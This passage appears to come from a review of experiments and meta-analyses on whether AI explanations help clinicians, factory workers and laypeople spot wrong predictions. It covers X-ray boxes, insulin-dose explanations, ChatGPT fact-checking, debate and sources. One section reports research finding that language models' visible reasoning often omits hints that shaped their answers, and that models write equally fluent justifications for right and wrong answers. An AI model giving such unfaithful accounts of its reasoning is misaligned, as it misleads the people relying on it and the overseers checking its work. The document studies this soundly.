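The type of explanation also affects how readily doctors follow advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated program. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. Radiologists on the research team created both kinds of explanation, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to good-looking displays rather than to the output of a particular method.

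| Correct diagnoses | Boxes on the image | Typical image for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes significantly improved diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians misdiagnosed about three quarters of the cases with either display, and the small difference between the displays could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds instead of 23. The researchers concluded that boxes encourage physicians to rely on advice without checking it, whether or not it is right.

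Boxes had the largest advantage over typical images for a rib fracture. When the program correctly reported the fracture, 45 of 70 physicians (64%) gave the right diagnosis if they were shown a box, compared with 42 of 91 (46%) if they were shown a typical image. A fracture is easy to miss, and a picture of someone else's fracture doesn't show where to look for this one. The box shows where to look, as the heatmap does on a circuit board, except that it can also direct a physician to a spot that seems to support a wrong diagnosis.

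The researchers gave each piece of advice a random confidence score between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with typical images only if the score was high, and radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes with a high score easily persuaded the non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of typical images with a low score. But the boxes were more precise when the score was high, so the score may not be the only cause. Nobody in the experiment saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either display was better than none.

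An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues compared X-rays with and without marks. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) report in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* that the marks significantly improved the diagnoses of 117 internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) but not those of 106 radiologists (p = 0.12). The benefit arose when the advice was correct, so physicians could improve by following the marks without being able to judge them. The result therefore doesn't rule out that using an explanation requires expertise, even though that would predict a larger gain for radiologists. The two p-values also don't show that the effect differed between the groups.

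Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a study in which 41 physicians and pharmacists worked on chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones. In related interviews, clinicians said they skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down, or used them to confirm what they already thought.

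Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) report a more favourable result in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*. They showed medical experts examples that explained a classifier's diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The examples were chosen by Bayesian Teaching, a method based on a mathematical model of how people learn from examples. The experts approved the classifier's diagnosis more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But professionals can detect errors to some extent without explanations, as the factory workers who saw only a score did, so this finding alone doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

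### Brain scans and job applications

For some professionals, most of the benefit comes from the classifier's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the classifier's predictions and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. If every surgeon read every scan in each condition, the predictions added about 45 right answers out of 875 and the heatmaps added another seven. The gain from the heatmaps could be due to chance. With predictions alone, the surgeons were still wrong about 12% of the time, so there was room for the heatmaps to help.

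Professional status also doesn't guarantee that someone is good at the task. In five experiments on personnel selection, 1,403 people judged from résumés whether applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management. Three quarters of the advice they received was right. The participants in one experiment were 242 human resources employees with about three years' experience on average. Without advice, they were right on 68% of the résumés, the same as students in an otherwise identical experiment. Both groups often followed wrong advice.

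Only the last three experiments included explanations, and the 791 participants in those experiments were students, some of whom also worked. Highlighted words in the résumés did not significantly improve the students' decisions, whether the advice was right or wrong, even when they had unlimited time.

The researchers then tried a simpler display, with a bar for each criterion that was green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. If the advice was "unsuitable" but every bar was green, the contradiction should have been easy to see. This display did not significantly improve decisions either. It made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Some of them may have spotted the error, although one would then expect their decisions to improve too. No human-resources employees saw these displays. They might have used them better, but their results without explanations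 give little reason to expect it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) also found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, who saw both correct and incorrect AI feedback. Accuracy was low overall, partly because participants viewed the images on their own devices instead of clinical screens, which may reduce some of professionals' usual advantage. The radiologists who judged lung lesions also worked online, though they could enlarge the images.

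### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

If professionals check explanations against what they know, bad explanations should affect them differently from good ones. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with four junior and four senior clinicians in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommended an insulin dose, not a class label, so the clinicians could partly follow its recommendations.

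The clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone and then with the recommended dose. In a third round they also saw explanations, which listed the facts that had influenced the recommendation, such as a recent blood-sugar reading, and how far each had raised or lowered the dose. At least a week separated the rounds. The clinicians' doses differed from those a panel of specialists advised by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 when explanations were added. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect practice, since the clinicians saw the same cases each time.

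Without telling the clinicians, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations for ten cases so that facts appeared with the wrong effects. For example, a low blood-sugar reading might appear as a reason to give more insulin. The benefit of assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

This suggests that the clinicians absorbed the content of the explanations. The test also shows that a bad explanation can reduce the benefit of advice, as misleading explanations did in the logic puzzles. But because the researchers shuffled only the explanations and not the recommended doses, it doesn't show that a good explanation helps clinicians recognize bad advice. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may be because clinicians felt less sure of their doses. The study had only eight participants, so a few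 of them could have had a large effect on the result. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

The method He and colleagues used to make their ordinary explanations raises another problem for error detection. They designed the first version only to match the network's behaviour, and some of the results made no medical sense. One patient had received three units of insulin instead of six before lunch the previous day, and his blood sugar had risen after lunch. The explanation gave this combination as a reason to lower the next dose.

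To prevent such results, the researchers added rules based on medical knowledge. The revised method looks for the set of contributions α that minimises

$$\text{misfit}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{violation}_k(\alpha).$$

The first term measures how poorly the contributions match the network's behaviour. The second adds a penalty for each rule *k* that the contributions violate, weighted by that rule's λ. Specialists judged 52.5% of the items in the original explanations fully correct, compared with 74.3% in the revised ones.

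The revised explanations make more sense to doctors, but they may hide faults in the network. If the network does treat rising blood sugar as a reason for less insulin, the strange original explanation was evidence of a dangerous mistake, and the penalty removes that evidence. But the original explanation may have been wrong about the network, since it too was an approximation. A doctor who sees only the revised version can't tell which is true.

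### When expertise helps

The difference between the factory and the hospital depends partly on whether people can see the error once they know where to look. A missing component is obvious to almost anyone, which would explain why laypeople gained about as much from heatmaps as factory workers did. A faint shadow on a lung may be a lesion or a harmless overlap of normal structures, so a radiologist may remain uncertain even after examining the right spot. Expertise could matter more on tasks between these extremes, where specialists can recognise an error that laypeople can't. Few experiments have compared specialists and laypeople on such a task with both right and wrong predictions.

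The professional's own accuracy also matters, because she has to replace the classifier's label with a better one. The figures from Senoner and colleagues can be used to calculate how often people were right when they overruled the classifier.

| | Predictions overruled per person | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 17.0 of 200 | 25% |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 7.6 of 200 | 64% |
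| Radiologists, score only | 15.3 of 50 | 19% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 10.6 of 50 | 24% |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps were usually right when they overruled the classifier, whereas radiologists were usually wrong, with or without heatmaps. Part of the reason is that missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so it can make sense for radiologists to overrule many correct "no lesion" predictions to catch a few lesions. If they had accepted every prediction, they would have been right on 90% of the X-rays but missed two of the seven with lesions.

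Less experienced professionals can gain more from assistance because they have more wrong answers to correct. Junior clinicians improved their insulin doses significantly with explained recommendations, while senior clinicians hardly changed. But the results with shuffled explanations suggest that junior clinicians who improve by following good advice are also more likely to be misled when the advice or its explanation is bad.

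Someone who sees dust on a circuit board can dismiss the alarm without knowing anything else about the classifier, but recognising a fault that runs through the whole model requires knowing about its other decisions. To recognise that a model diagnoses pneumonia from age, a clinician has to connect a mark on the bones with a general pattern in the model's predictions, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw only six predictions each. Someone who examined heatmaps for several hundred patients before the hospital adopted the model would be more likely to notice that the marks were repeatedly outside the lungs.

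## Written reasons from language models

A program calculates each heatmap from a classifier's internal values, so a person who studies enough heatmaps can learn that the classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture. A language model's written reason has no such fixed link to its label. Suppose a model labels the concert review toxic and adds, "The comment expresses a wish to kill." It generates both the label and the reason by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. If the label comes first, the reason is text that plausibly follows it, whether or not the label is right.

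To prepare materials for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph both times. Neither paragraph could describe how ChatGPT had chosen the answer, because the researchers had chosen it. Yet nine of the 16 people they interviewed, all of whom had just used ChatGPT, took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it arrives at answers.

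Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Items that the models normally included in over 99% of their answers then appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often. But the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In an experiment in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint planted in the question only 51.4% of the time.

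A retrieved training case is real regardless of what the classifier predicts, and its true label may be evidence against the prediction. A language model can invent a fact that supports the label it predicts. But unlike a row of weights, a written reason contains claims that a reader can check.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The researchers sampled 200 claims, half of them true, that each take at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify. Each participant judged 20.

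The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, in the version of June 2023, which the researchers ran in July and August of that year. They gave it ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved for the claim, and asked it to say whether the claim was true and explain why in a short paragraph. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. (Without the paragraphs, it was right for 59.5%.)

Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claim, the second saw the ten paragraphs, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The fourth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs, the verdict and the explanation.

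| Shown with the claim | Correct answers, ChatGPT right | Correct answers, ChatGPT wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

(The accuracy figures come from the paper. To calculate d′, an answer that matches ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.)

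Over all claims, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% without help. With explanations, they also took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people with explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and were less accurate on those claims than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

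By these figures, explanations lead to more correct answers than passages do only if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. ChatGPT was just above that level. Accepting every verdict would have been correct on 78% of claims, slightly more than any group achieved.

The experiment did not test showing people the verdict without the reasons, so the verdict alone may have caused most of the harm when it was wrong, and the reasons may have added little. Each group also made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

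### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides of a claim, hoping to make them less willing to accept wrong verdicts. On claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with one explanation to 56% with two (p = 0.009). On claims it had got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008). The gap between how often people accepted right verdicts and how often they accepted wrong ones grew from 22 to 29 percentage points, but d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, hardly changed. Much of the effect could therefore be that ChatGPT influenced people less overall, since those who saw two explanations had no single verdict to follow.

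The display fails when the explanation for the wrong side is convincing. One false claim stated that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation for it repeated that he was third, as if Wikipedia supported this. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which explanation is right.

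In longer versions of this set-up, called debate, two copies of a model argue over several rounds and a person decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one model argue for one answer. The models could read a text that the judges could not, so a debate could bring out quotations that a single model arguing for the wrong answer left out.

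Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words per statement. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When people instead heard one advocate, which might be defending either statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

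This is weaker support for debate than it seems. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a final difference of nine points between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues did include answers without explanations. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers prepared with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in summer 2024. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half the people in a pilot study knew the right one.

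Theta answered half the questions correctly. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both the explanation and the links. Each participant saw all four formats, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
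|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When people saw only the answers, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers seem plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper does not report a significant difference between the two. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, a significant difference (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up by almost nine points.

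Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants clicked on at least one link in 26% of the cases where they had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were none. The people who clicked may have done better simply because they were more careful. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

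### Evidence on the same screen

Following links takes effort, so in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence one click away on the same screen. They recruited 208 participants, having calculated in advance that they needed 207 for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Everyone saw the same eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download, had labelled each claim true or false using two documents. Its labels were right for four claims and wrong for four, and high and low certainty scores were equally common in both sets.

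All participants saw the label and the certainty score, and could open the two documents. One group got no explanation. A second read why the model had chosen the label. A third read an explanation of the certainty score that showed where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. One claim, for example, was that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. The model labelled it false with 31% certainty, and the second group read that the original quotation was only about badly sited windmills.

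For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the label or do more research. In an earlier trial run, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, but they read the documents and ignored the model.

| Explanation | Right labels used | Wrong labels used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the label | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
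| Reasons for the certainty score | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

(The paper gives the percentages, from which d′ follows.)

People told right labels from wrong ones about as well as the groups that saw passages in the 2023 experiment, and written explanations made no detectable difference to how well they did this (p = 0.91). The explanations do seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83% of the group without them opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them. Participants still rated the explanations as more helpful than no explanation.

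The control group makes this experiment a better test of written reasons than the 2023 one, but every group had the documents, so the results can't show how much they helped. The experiment also covers only eight claims, and someone who chose more research may have thought the label was probably right. Warren and colleagues conclude that written reasons need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence, but with about 70 people per group, a small increase in overreliance could have gone unnoticed.

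### Visible reasoning text

Reasoning models write a long text working through a problem before they answer, and many products show this text or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave such text to people who could follow it but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant got eight problems, of which DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had solved four correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people.

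| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against improve people's judgement. People with the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between the two rates was as wide as with arguments for and against. People with summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements and the paper reports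 no significance tests, so the figures can't establish a ranking of these types of explanation.

People's impressions of the reasoning text were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the text helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the cases where they found the text helpful and 44% of the cases where they did not.

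Explanations helped more clearly on law-school admission questions, where Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from adding an expert's arguments to a confidence score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the model's answer were right on 48.5% of the questions, and people who also saw explanations from a language model were right on 72.5%. The model itself scored 60%. Explanations also made people more likely to reach the correct answer after wrong advice, though they still did so less than half the time. To reach 72.5% overall, they must have followed at least 87% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% among those who saw only the answer. The published statistics suggest only 80 to 90 participants in total, but the difference is too large to dismiss. These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers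 could check each step of the argument against the text.

The layout of the reasons can also affect how well people judge when to trust a model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed 204 people reasons from GPT-5.4 either as prose or as a diagram of claims and objections. The diagrams brought people's trust closer to the model's actual correctness on verbal problems, but people found them tiring. On visual problems, the diagrams moved trust further from correctness, although people liked them more.

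### Contradictions and sources as signs of error

Fluent prose is weak evidence that a label is right, because a language model writes equally fluently for right and wrong answers. Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues used a seven-point scale to rate how well each response justified its answer. When the responses included no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

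A reader who doesn't know the subject can still notice when an explanation contradicts the verdict. One true claim in the 2023 experiment was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but in its explanation it correctly copied from Wikipedia that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. When people in the group with explanations alone rejected a wrong verdict, a contradiction of this kind was their reason in 40.7% of cases.

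Arguments for both sides gave people a similar clue, because ChatGPT sometimes could not argue for the wrong side and admitted the opposite. For example, when the claim was that only one original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had survived as a verified prop, both texts acknowledged that there was more than one. In 26.9% of the answers that Si and colleagues analysed, people said they had gone with the verdict on which both sides agreed.

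Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 right ones did. One, about Brazil, answered "yes", then gave the country's population as 213 million out of a total of 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the difference may have arisen because those three questions were easier.

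The absence of a contradiction is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and that a quarter of its wrong explanations contain a contradiction but none of its right ones do. Among explanations without a contradiction, the share of wrong answers is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75} \approx 0.16,$$

compared with 0.20 before anyone reads the text. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, which would make this warning rarer even among their wrong answers.

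A missing step is harder to see than a contradiction, which readers can spot by comparing two statements in the text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people often didn't notice when researchers had removed a step from a model's reasoning, perhaps because readers fill in the step themselves.

A source can reveal an error in a consistent explanation because the model did not write the source to support the label. For example, if ChatGPT says that Torre ranks third, a page of baseball records can show that he ranks fifth. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

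However, the source has to contain the relevant fact. In the 2023 experiment, the retrieved passages lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 67.6% of those claims, compared with 80.4% of the others, and people who read the passages were also less accurate on them. ChatGPT and the readers relied on the same search results, so the passages were less useful on the claims where ChatGPT was more often wrong.

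## What the studies show when pooled

Many experiments on explanations were too small to detect a benefit of a few percentage points, but pooling their results might reveal one. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the experiments use different tasks and scoring, it first converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

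### What explanations add to a prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. Each article compared how often separate groups of people made correct decisions.

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval | In points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | about 8 |
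| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | about 1.4 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | about 1 |

(The last column is not in the paper. It assumes that participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.)

The effect of 0.52 includes the benefit of seeing the predictions. The effect of 0.09 measures only what the explanations add, because both groups saw a prediction. It comes from 68 comparisons with about 7,700 participants. If people are right on 75% of cases with the prediction alone, an effect of 0.09 would raise their accuracy to about 76.4%. Some of the groups without explanations also saw a confidence score, so those comparisons tested explanations against more than the prediction alone.

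The conversion into points depends partly on how many cases each participant judges, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer cases. If everyone has an 80% chance of being right on each case, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 13 points with 10 cases and 6 points with 50. A two-point gain is then 0.16 standard deviations with 10 cases and 0.35 with 50.

The interval around 0.09 may be too narrow, and a slightly wider one would include zero. Several comparisons often come from the same experiment and share a task, classifier and comparison group. Haag divided each comparison group among the comparisons that shared it, to avoid counting anyone twice, but otherwise treated all 68 comparisons as independent.

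The results also vary more than chance would explain (heterogeneity). A common measure, I², estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error. It was 86% for the comparison with no help and 50% for the comparison with predictions alone. When Haag removed the five most unusual results from the second comparison, I² fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. Removing extreme results usually lowers I², but the stable average shows that the small benefit was not produced by a few unusual experiments.

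### Risk of bias

Haag rated the studies with the Cochrane Risk of Bias tool, a standard set of questions about randomised trials, such as how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded anyone afterwards, and whether they reported results selectively. In many of the studies, the researchers gave too little information about how they assigned participants, or did not check whether the groups were alike at the start. Some excluded participants after assigning them, which can leave one group more careful than another, as may have happened in the sparrow experiment. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 studies and high in four, and had some concerns about the other 12.

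The benefit of explanations over predictions alone was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.02), and Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than the overall average suggests. (The paper gives p = 0.02 for the 0.11 as well, but the interval it prints, from −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero, so the two don't fit together.)

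The high-risk studies supplied only nine of the 68 comparisons, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks or displays. A higher risk of bias also did not always go with a larger estimated benefit. When the comparison was with no help, the estimate was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns about bias, though this difference could be due to chance.

Without the high-risk studies, the estimated benefit over predictions alone falls only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07, but is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The evidence for a very small benefit is slightly less certain, and the data are still compatible with a gain of about two points. For the low-risk studies alone, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, or from a loss of about half a point to a gain of two.

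### Differences between types of explanation

Haag compared feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations. For the concert review, a counterfactual explanation might be that the label would have been "not toxic" if the reader had written "I would pay to see them" instead of "I would kill to see them". The moderator then knows that the label depended on the word "kill", and can judge whether it should have.

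Haag also counted anchors as counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule giving the parts of the input that are enough to produce the label, whatever the rest contains. For example, the rule might be that the classifier labels any comment containing the word "kill" as toxic.

| Type of explanation | Benefit over the prediction alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
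| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The pooled results don't show that feature-based explanations work better than examples, even though only the feature-based ones had a statistically significant benefit. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. The interval for examples is more than twice as wide, probably because fewer experiments tested them, and it contains the whole interval for features. Examples could therefore be just as helpful as features, or more so.

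To find out whether features work better, one has to test the difference between the two estimates, which is only 0.04. If the estimates are independent, their margins of error combine as follows:

$$(0.11 - 0.07) \pm \sqrt{0.085^2 + 0.205^2} \approx 0.04 \pm 0.22$$

On the scale used above, features could therefore be about four points better than examples or three points worse. Haag's own test of all three types also found no significant difference (p = 0.49). With intervals this wide, the test could have missed differences of several points, so the data do not justify Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance.

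### Other syntheses

Haag's average is close to an earlier one from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), whose first author also led the hotel-review experiment. The meta-analysis included nine articles, six of which compared explanations with predictions alone. These six provided 11 comparisons with 999 participants, and the average benefit was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

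The average of so few results is sensitive to any single one. The largest benefit, 1.36, came from an experiment on insulin doses in which only 15 people saw examples. Using the paper's weights, leaving this result out lowers the average from 0.07 to about 0.01. The worst result, −0.55, came from an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues on whether defendants would reoffend. People were right 63.9% of the time with the prediction alone and 60.0% when they also saw an anchor. In the same researchers' second experiment, on incomes, accuracy was 70% without anchors and 73% with them.

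Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably fall. It runs from −0.59 to 0.74, or from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about 11 if the standard deviation is 15. A designer can therefore learn little from the average about whether a particular display will help.

The two meta-analyses also treat confidence scores differently. Haag counts a label with a confidence score as help without an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted the score as an explanation, so two of their 11 comparisons test confidence scores. Without those two, their average is about 0.09, again with the published weights, which is the same as Haag's.

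Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. People helped by an AI system outperformed people alone by 0.65 standard deviations when the system gave no explanation and by 0.62 when it did. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.21 without explanations and 0.25 with them. Explanations made no significant difference in either comparison, and the researchers suggest that the field give them less attention.

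Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more experiments than Haag, but their result is weaker evidence on explanations. They compared results with explanations to results without them across all the experiments, so the two sets may differ in tasks, classifiers and participants. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, who differed only in what they saw.

A newer result points the other way but has the same weakness. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make images. Gains over unaided people were larger when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the researchers tested many other characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory.

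Averages can also hide a benefit that occurs only under certain conditions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for the 2024 study. In the few that gave people feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone, especially if they also saw explanations. There are too few of these experiments to show that combining feedback with explanations works, but they are a reason to test the combination directly.

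### What overall accuracy leaves out

All these averages measure overall performance, usually accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at detecting errors. With two classes and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a 1.4-point gain in accuracy could mean that people accept its correct labels 3 percentage points more often and its wrong labels 5 points more often (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4). It could also mean that they accept correct labels as often as before and wrong ones 7 points less often (0.2 × 7 = 1.4), and the two results would count equally in a meta-analysis.

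An average can also be close to zero because opposite effects cancel out. The experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled include the one on toxic comments, where the classifier was right on 37.5% of the items, and the one on incomes, where it was right on 75%. If explanations made people follow the classifier more in both experiments, their accuracy would tend to fall on the comments and rise on the incomes, and the average would show little effect.

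Vaccaro and colleagues themselves criticise the use of a single accuracy figure. They note that in radiology or bail decisions a rare error can have extremely serious consequences, so people may be worth including if they prevent such errors, even when the system alone is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

Haag's category of example-based explanations covers both examples shown with their true labels and examples shown with the classifier's earlier predictions, which give people very different information. The difference seemed to matter a great deal in the individual experiments, where people rejected wrong predictions mostly when they could see that the classifier had failed on similar cases. The pooled figure of 0.07 for examples therefore can't show whether displays that reveal such failures help.

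Haag's analysis does not include the experiment that best supports labelled examples. In that experiment, Chen and colleagues had the same 26 people judge incomes or biographies on their own, with features, and with examples. Haag excluded such designs because practice in one condition can affect results in the next. Haag's three types also leave out named concepts and reasons written by language models.

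Schemmer and colleagues addressed error detection more directly when they reviewed the nine articles individually. They cite three as evidence that explanations make people accept more advice, and only one as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. One of the three is the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where only the confidence score had a detectable effect, so only the other two are evidence about explanations in the narrower sense.

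In the one favourable article, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. Examples helped them recognise wrong predictions, although they preferred rule-based explanations and trusted those more. By contrast, Alufaisan and colleagues found that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and that anchor explanations did not change this. A review that counts findings in each direction doesn't estimate how large the effects are.

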